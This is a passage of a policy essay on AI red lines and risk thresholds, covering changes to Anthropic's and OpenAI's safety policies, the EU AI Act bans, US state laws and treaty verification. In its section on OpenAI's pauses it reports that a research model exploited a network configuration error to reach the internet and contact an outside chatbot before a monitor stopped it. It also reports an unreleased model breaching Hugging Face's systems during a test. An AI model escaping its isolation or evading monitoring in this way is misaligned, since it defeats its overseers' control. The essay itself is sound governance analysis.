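| October 2024 | At Anthropic, a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more testing, and no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | At the levels first chosen, the ability did not require them |
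| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reach the one below | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI moves persuasion out of its framework | The framework now covers only risks that meet five criteria, such as being instantaneous or irremediable |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's security standard stops covering theft by sophisticated insiders | The dangers at that level do not mainly come from theft |
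| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause if it cannot keep the risk acceptable | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| July 2026 | Anthropic specifies that its research threshold does not apply if progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration |

Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted that Anthropic treated the model as needing level 3 protections without having published the detailed warning signs for level 4 that it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic pointed out that it did define level 4 capability thresholds.

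Changes to a policy can also improve it. Anthropic added its threshold for AI research in 2024, and in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews. Anthropic also publishes a log of changes. The SaferAI assessors argue that without such logs and reasons for each change, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

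The most important change came in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

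Anthropic defends dropping the pledge by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

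*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay written in a personal capacity and not on Anthropic's behalf, defends the change. It points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reply, asks whether Anthropic broke its promises and whether it had benefited from people's trust in them.

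Anthropic may be right that stopping unilaterally would do little good, but its argument applies whenever a serious rival exists, which is also when commercial pressure is strongest. A limit that doesn't hold under those conditions can't serve as an intolerable risk threshold, which is meant to stop a company that would prefer to continue.

### Anthropic and the factor of two

Anthropic's threshold for automated research addresses the danger that AI could speed up its own development so much that people can't make it safe in time. A company meets the threshold if AI could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration". The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would have seen without significant help from AI, and automation must plausibly be a substantial cause.

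Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' worth in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain, because 9 × 9 = 81.

Anthropic's policy originally referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April 2026. Staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Self-reports like these are unreliable, but under the rejected reading Anthropic would probably have crossed the threshold already.

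Anthropic found it hard to decide whether it had reached even the narrower threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". METR (2026), an independent evaluator, then reviewed the company's first Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. One weakness was a staff survey that METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk.

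In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a statement that the company plausibly exceeded two overall. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2.

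METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. With 11 weeks' access to internal data and staff, METR estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. The interval includes both clear compliance and a clear breach, so the measurement alone couldn't show whether the threshold had been crossed.

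Anthropic updated its position on the AI self-improvement threshold in its filings shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public. On 2 November, it said it might soon reach the threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. In its amended S-1 filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

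Using expectations is the cautious choice, because a company that waits for proof of runaway acceleration may have little time left to respond. It also made the announcement less demanding. The policy required Anthropic to pursue more ambitious security research, log all its critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results with outside review, but it did not require a halt. Anthropic must obtain a full external review of reports that cover a model above the threshold and leave out important evidence. If no current model is above the threshold, Anthropic could argue that this duty does not yet apply.

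Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the trust must approve that decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who also rules on how to interpret the policy, is company co-founder Sam McCandlish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

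McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety measures. Anthropic also said it was considering changes to the policy to keep humans in control of model development. It later disclosed a six-week delay to the initial training of new frontier models, which the research threshold did not itself require.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped training twice in the same period. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, the AI model host, during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage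 of training, for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a reasonable example of a threshold working. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI called its evidence on Astra preliminary and applied stricter controls without waiting for certainty. The Critical level requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI kept many Astra projects paused until their computing environments met the new standard. However, the breach had embarrassed the company, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have done as much because of the threshold alone.

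In September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and a threshold played no obvious part in the halt. It followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses and got limited access to the internet, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The model contacted an outside chatbot before a monitoring model detected it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

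OpenAI's 2025 framework had no High or Critical level for behaviour such as a model getting around its isolation. It listed "undermining safeguards" and "autonomous replication" only as subjects for research, because OpenAI had not yet developed the threat models and tests to track them. When a model did get around its isolation, OpenAI therefore had to decide without a preset limit that this was serious enough to stop work. The decision seems right, but a company under more commercial pressure could have judged the same event to be minor. Red lines on behaviour would help, since an escape from a test environment is easier to recognise than a dangerous level of skill.

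Training resumed with no live internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI described a safety review between research, internal use and public release, and introduced safety cases and a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. According to The Insider, every task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, and the system blocks all requests if it fails.

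In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had been more modest, calling rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging the difficulty of making them as strong as those in aviation or nuclear power. Safety cases also need a defined limit to argue towards. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to invent their own definition of severe harm, and OpenAI itself judges whether its combined protections are "sufficient". Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review that decision, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process.

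OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approach or cross the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company says it is applying tougher safeguards than before. Even so, a developer that revises its limits as it reaches them is deciding about a particular product, which setting limits in advance was supposed to avoid.

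### Whether companies should set the limit

Companies have a strong case that they know the most. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, so outsiders who looked only at public models could reasonably have concluded that progress had barely changed. METR took 11 weeks to reach its findings, and Anthropic finished training up to two more models in that time. A regulator that had to approve every response to an incident would probably be even slower, while OpenAI stopped its own training as soon as it understood what had happened.

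These advantages help a company most in estimating a risk and responding to it, but they give it no special insight into how much risk other people should bear. Newman and colleagues make a similar point about food and medicines, where the law doesn't let manufacturers alone judge safety. They found it "chilling" that Google alone decided how to determine its threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next.

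The conflict of interest is especially direct for automated research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's business plan as depending on AI that helps build better AI, and notes its claim that it would lose to rivals without this. Anthropic's research threshold therefore limits something the company believes it needs to survive. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so a long pause would leave it paying for computers it couldn't fully use.

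A company that holds back alone risks falling behind its competitors, but the events of 2026 show that companies can do it. OpenAI paused for 11 days and said that this put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Its expanded monitoring alone increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. However, the pauses lasted only days or weeks, and neither company has shown that it would give up a profitable model permanently.

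Outside evaluators can narrow the gap in knowledge without taking over the company. METR reached its own conclusions and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models. But Anthropic invited METR and could remove any non-public information from its report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing this evidence would have shown rivals how to go faster, and accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check. The risk of helping rivals is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep secrets.

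The companies now say that others should have a role. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is for third parties to govern all frontier developers, and Amodei has proposed legislation on the pace of development. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and they say society should decide how far, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Their text does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

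OpenAI would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Before society could choose a limit based on perplexity, someone outside the companies would have to be able to measure it.

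## Red lines in law and international agreements

A government can impose the same limit on every company operating in its territory, so no company can object that its rivals will carry on regardless. The EU has banned some uses of AI, but for the risk of the largest catastrophes, the EU and three American states mainly require companies to set their own limits. International campaigners want governments to set these limits too, and they cite the treaties on chemical and biological weapons among their models.

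### Uses that the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that nobody may sell or use in the EU. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring, which means treating people badly because of unrelated behaviour
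- predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately
- reading people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- identifying people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions

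Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

These red lines apply to uses and involve no estimate of probability. A city that scores its residents can't defend itself by showing that the scores rarely hurt anyone. The first two bans are less absolute because they apply only when the harm is "significant", which the law does not define numerically.

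The European Parliament and the national governments wrote the list of bans, so politicians who answer to voters set the red lines. The European Commission then consulted on how to interpret the bans. It asked for examples of AI systems and of practical problems that its guidelines could clear up, so the consultation did not reopen the choice of which practices to ban.

The public played little part in the EU AI Office's consultation on the AI bans. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), written by a Brussels think tank for the Commission, found that 47.2% of responses came from industry bodies and from companies that supply or use AI. Ordinary citizens sent 5.74%, about 22 of roughly 380. Many respondents could not tell where "manipulation" begins, especially in marketing. Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Commission adopted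 its non-binding guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect.

### How the list grew

The European Commission has to consider every year whether the list of banned practices needs changing. Its first review, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), sets two conditions for a new ban, neither of which concerns the likelihood of harm. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without already being on the list, and other EU laws must leave a gap.

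Most member states at the Commission's meeting saw no need for new bans, mainly because enforcement had not begun and they had little experience to judge by. One state suggested banning AI intended to develop or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing law covered this well enough, but promised to watch the issue.

It also drew on 547 responses to a consultation in summer 2025, including 150 from companies, the largest group. Of the 138 people who answered as individuals, all but 14 described themselves as experts, academics, AI providers or something similar. Just over 10% of all respondents proposed new bans. The Commission assumed that everyone who skipped the question was satisfied with the list, so this figure is a poor guide to support for new bans.

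The Commission learned more from records of actual harm. It reviewed 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected from January 2024 to May 2025. About 30% deserved a closer look, and two-thirds of those, or roughly 760, either fell under an existing ban or resembled a banned practice. One notable gap was that no ban covered AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban on manipulation did not apply, because such a system does not manipulate its victims into doing anything.

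Legislators were probably already acting on this. According to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, approved two new bans on 29 June 2026, less than six weeks after the Commission reported. The bans took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), bringing the total to ten. The same law postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

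The sexual-image bans followed a long record of incidents with identifiable victims. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* notes that by early 2026, regulators including Britain's Ofcom had also opened formal investigations into AI companies over such images. Waiting for incidents before adding red lines is workable when each incident is small, but it would be a terrible way to decide on a ban concerning pandemics.

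### A ban that good safeguards can satisfy

The new bans cover any tool intended to make the forbidden images. They cover a general image generator only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and its provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, according to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), "adequate" safeguards must match the best current practice and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Suggested measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

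The EU's rule for general image generators is closer to an intolerable risk threshold than a red line, because a provider can comply by reducing the risk far enough. The law doesn't define how far is enough. If people asked a popular generator for forbidden images 10,000 times a day and its safeguards stopped 99.9% of the attempts, it would still produce ten a day, or 3,650 a year. A regulator or a court will have to decide whether that reduction is sufficient.

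Lawmakers had a good reason to avoid an absolute rule. The preamble says the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images, and a generator that can draw a realistic person can usually be misused to draw a naked one. An unconditional ban on the capability would therefore have outlawed most image generators.

### Who sets the level for catastrophes

Article 5 of the AI Act does not ban AI that helps people make biological weapons or that escapes human control. The Act instead addresses these dangers by requiring providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do so. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners.

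The code requires each signatory to explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The signatory must divide each risk into measurable tiers, usually defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the one the model has reached, and the signatory must leave a margin of safety. It may develop or release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable by these criteria. All signatories must consider four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

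A company that signs the code therefore has to set an intolerable risk threshold, but it chooses the level itself and has wide freedom over the method. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term, and that specialists don't agree on what the state of the art is.

The code is still stronger than the commitments that companies made in Seoul, because a regulator backs it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that break the AI Act's rules. It could tell a company that its criteria are too lax, but the law gives no figure to compare them with, so the Commission would have to establish this case by case.

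### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does give figures. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
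- it carries out a cyber attack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- it evades the control of its developer or user

These figures define how severe a catastrophe must be, but a risk threshold also needs a probability, and the law sets no maximum. It leaves each company to decide how much catastrophic risk to accept. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

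Legislators who wanted to set a probability could have used existing estimates. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster of roughly this size by the end of 2050. With an estimate that high, a limit of, say, 1% would be awkward to write into law, because lawmakers would have to explain how the industry as a whole could meet it.

California and New York both came close to stricter laws. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling harms such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar prohibition, which applied to harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December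 after agreeing amendments that modelled it on SB 53 and removed the prohibition. Under either bill as originally passed, a court could have overruled a company's view of its own risk, and judges are used to interpreting the word "unreasonable", vague as it is.

In its final form, the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. Fines for breaking one of the EU's bans can reach 7%.

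Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit is most useful when the auditor has something definite to check. The SaferAI assessors found that many companies' frameworks promise only to keep "severe" risks "acceptable". An auditor can confirm that a company with such a framework followed its procedures, but can't determine whether its models are safe enough.

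### Lists of lines that governments might adopt

The best-known list of red lines drawn up by scientists came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. Its five lines cover self-copying, power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and deception. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, accept the list as a first step but call it "somewhat ad hoc", because no theory explains why it contains these five lines and no others. They would start by analysing how AI could destroy humanity, and grade each danger by the share of people it affects, how badly it harms them and how long recovery would take. They argue that red lines are needed as well as efforts to give AI good values, because a red line should prevent a catastrophe even if those efforts fail.

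A campaign run by The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. The call has more than 300 individual signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some signatories work for companies that the red lines would restrict, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, also signed.

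The call contains no specific red lines, and the campaign's website gives only examples, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The campaign invites people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign, so the call is not a public petition.

At the Athens Roundtable in London on 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks nobody should ever permit. The Future Society, which hosted the session, published the proposed red lines in February 2026 and warned that they had notable support but not full consensus. Participants spoke on condition of anonymity, so readers can't tell whether a proposal came from a government, a company or a campaigner.

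| Subject | Beijing scientists | Global Call's examples | Athens discussions | EU bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI that copies or improves itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deceiving the people who oversee AI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manipulating people | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | Yes | No |
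| Mass surveillance and social scoring | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sexual images of children | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Beijing list and the EU's bans do not overlap. The scientists wanted to prevent catastrophes, most of which have never happened, and wrote rules about how AI systems behave. EU legislators wanted to protect individual rights, and mostly wrote rules about how people use AI. The two later lists combine both aims, which helps to attract a wide range of supporters but makes a single agreement harder to negotiate.

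The campaign reports that the same six subjects came up independently in each of six workshops it held in five countries: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is some evidence of agreement, but one campaign held all the workshops. The report on the Athens workshop lists two more subjects, the control of critical infrastructure and human rights. For example, participants there wanted to forbid AI from deciding criminal sentences. Such subjects could easily disappear as the organisers look for common ground.

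### The deadline at the end of 2026

The Global Call urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Its organisers suggested that countries could endorse some first lines at the AI summit in India in February, that a UN meeting in Geneva in July could produce a clear list, and that by December the General Assembly could pass a resolution or a group of ministers could issue a statement.

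Even if governments had followed every step, they would have missed the deadline as worded in the call. The resolution would only have invited negotiations and the ministers' statement would only have started them, while a binding treaty with inspectors would have come years later.

By early December governments had not reached such an agreement. An update the campaign wrote before the Geneva meeting mentions talks with diplomats from more than 20 countries, but no new red line that governments had jointly adopted. Few occasions remain in the year. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and France's G7 presidency, which named AI safety as a priority, ends on 31 December.

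The US position makes a late breakthrough unlikely. At a summit in 2026, Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed the need for AI guardrails. But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Governments have agreed on a few narrower points. In 2024 the United States and China both accepted that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, though it isn't binding. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the countries that join it and requires them to consider whether some uses need a ban, but doesn't name any.

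The Athens participants mostly thought waiting for an ambitious treaty would be a mistake. They preferred to write red lines into government purchasing rules, loan conditions and laws for particular industries, and to draft model laws that countries could adapt. This approach takes longer to produce a worldwide rule, but each step has some effect even if the next one never happens.

### What made weapons bans verifiable

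Campaigners often cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical, listed or not, as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, in a quantity that fits the purpose. It also limits each country to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals. Governments declare their sites, and inspectors visit them, check the records, count containers and take samples. Inspection is possible because the banned chemicals are physical, bulky and identifiable in a laboratory.

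The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, contains a similar ban but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s working on a system of inspections, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Germs are much harder to police than chemicals. A tiny sample can grow into a large stock, so counting containers shows very little, and a laboratory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons.

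A trained AI model is more like a germ than a chemical, because anyone who has the file can easily copy it, and the same file may help both a medical student and a terrorist. Training a frontier model is more like running a chemical factory, because it takes a huge number of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. A treaty would therefore have a better chance of verifying who trains large models than of tracking the models afterwards.

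The Athens participants suggested that companies renting out computing power could log very large jobs and report them to regulators. Developers could also make cryptographic commitments, which are records of a model's abilities and limits that developers fix before release and can't change later without detection. The participants also recognized the main weakness of monitoring computing power. Training would no longer stand out if better methods let a developer reach the same capability with far fewer chips.

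Computing records also can't show whether a model deceives its testers or seeks power, so inspectors would need to test the model itself. Military red lines are even harder to verify, because an inspector who finds that a person approves every strike can't easily tell whether that person is making a decision or "rubber-stamping" what the machine proposes.

Several Athens participants suggested using court rulings to apply existing weapons treaties to AI instead of negotiating a new treaty. If a treaty forbids countries to help anyone acquire biological weapons, a court might hold that this covers help from an AI model. That would avoid years of bargaining, but the biological convention would still have no inspectors. The idea is more promising for chemical weapons, whose treaty has an inspectorate. By March 2026, the inspectorate had begun listing ways people might misuse AI.

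The chemical convention has limits too, because the 72,000 tonnes include only what governments declared. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over its declared stockpile, yet the inspectorate's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Verification makes cheating more likely to be caught but does not guarantee it. For AI, a single undeclared copy of a dangerous model could matter as much as an entire undeclared chemical stockpile.

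### Vague lines and impossible proofs

Critics say that many proposed red lines are too vague to enforce. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, acknowledges this problem and suggests that regulators first describe behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then use specific cases to narrow the grey area between them.

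The method will work better for some lines than for others. Whether an AI system copied itself to another machine without permission is a yes-or-no question. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, as the essay notes, since an assistant that requests more computing time to finish a task is gaining resources for an innocent reason. The essay suggests defining it as an action that gives the system a substantially greater ability to achieve its goals in future, but people could still disagree about what counts as "substantially". Developers already use AI to help build better AI, so several Athens participants expected any limit on self-improvement to look arbitrary. A numerical threshold, such as Anthropic's doubling of the rate of progress, would at least be definite, though METR's attempt to measure that rate shows how hard it would be to enforce.

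A second objection is that developers can't prove that a model will never cross a line. The essay agrees that they "probably" can't for current language models, because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough and determined users keep finding prompts that get round the safeguards. It argues that the burden of proof should still fall on the developer. Nuclear regulators set the required level of safety according to what the public needs, and they don't let a company run a reactor if it can't meet that level.

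The comparison with nuclear power is fair, but few supporters of red lines mention that if current models can't meet the standard, a strict rule would take them off the market until someone invents a different kind of AI. Governments are very unlikely to do that to products that more than a billion people use. The EU faced the same difficulty on a small scale with sexual images, and accepted the best available safeguards instead of requiring proof. A similar compromise seems likely for most behavioural lines, at least at first. It would be far too weak for a model that could help start a pandemic, because a single failure might be enough to cause one. For such a model, it would be more reasonable to require proof or to keep the dangerous capability out of general release.

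### Lines that bind only the cautious

The objection governments take most seriously is that a red line puts those who respect it at a disadvantage to those who don't. Athens participants expected states to claim exemptions for national security, arguing that they must win a race against their rivals. The AI Act already leaves military uses to national governments.

Companies can face the same problem when their customers are governments. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Such limits work only as long as every capable supplier insists on them, and more than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to do so.

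Supporters reply that rivals have agreed on limits before. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, because each feared the outcomes the treaties were meant to prevent. Smaller countries have also acted without the great powers, as when they banned landmines in 1997.

The record of these treaties is mixed. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty after Russia, which never joined it, invaded Ukraine. Countries tend to keep such promises when breaking them brings little advantage, but breaking a promise on frontier AI may bring a great deal. This is a reason to start with red lines that governments can respect without giving up much, such as human control of nuclear launches. Another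 is a ban on helping private groups make biological weapons, since no state gains much from terrorists being able to make them.

A group of willing countries could achieve less with AI than with landmines, because nearly all the most capable models come from companies in the United States and China. The group could still set rules for products sold in its markets. The EU's new bans apply to any image generator offered in Europe, wherever the company is based, and a large company may find it simpler to use the same safeguards everywhere. Some Athens participants feared that companies would threaten to withdraw their products instead. Market rules also don't protect against models that are never offered in Europe or that people can download from anywhere. Red lines for those models would need the agreement of the country where the developer trains them.
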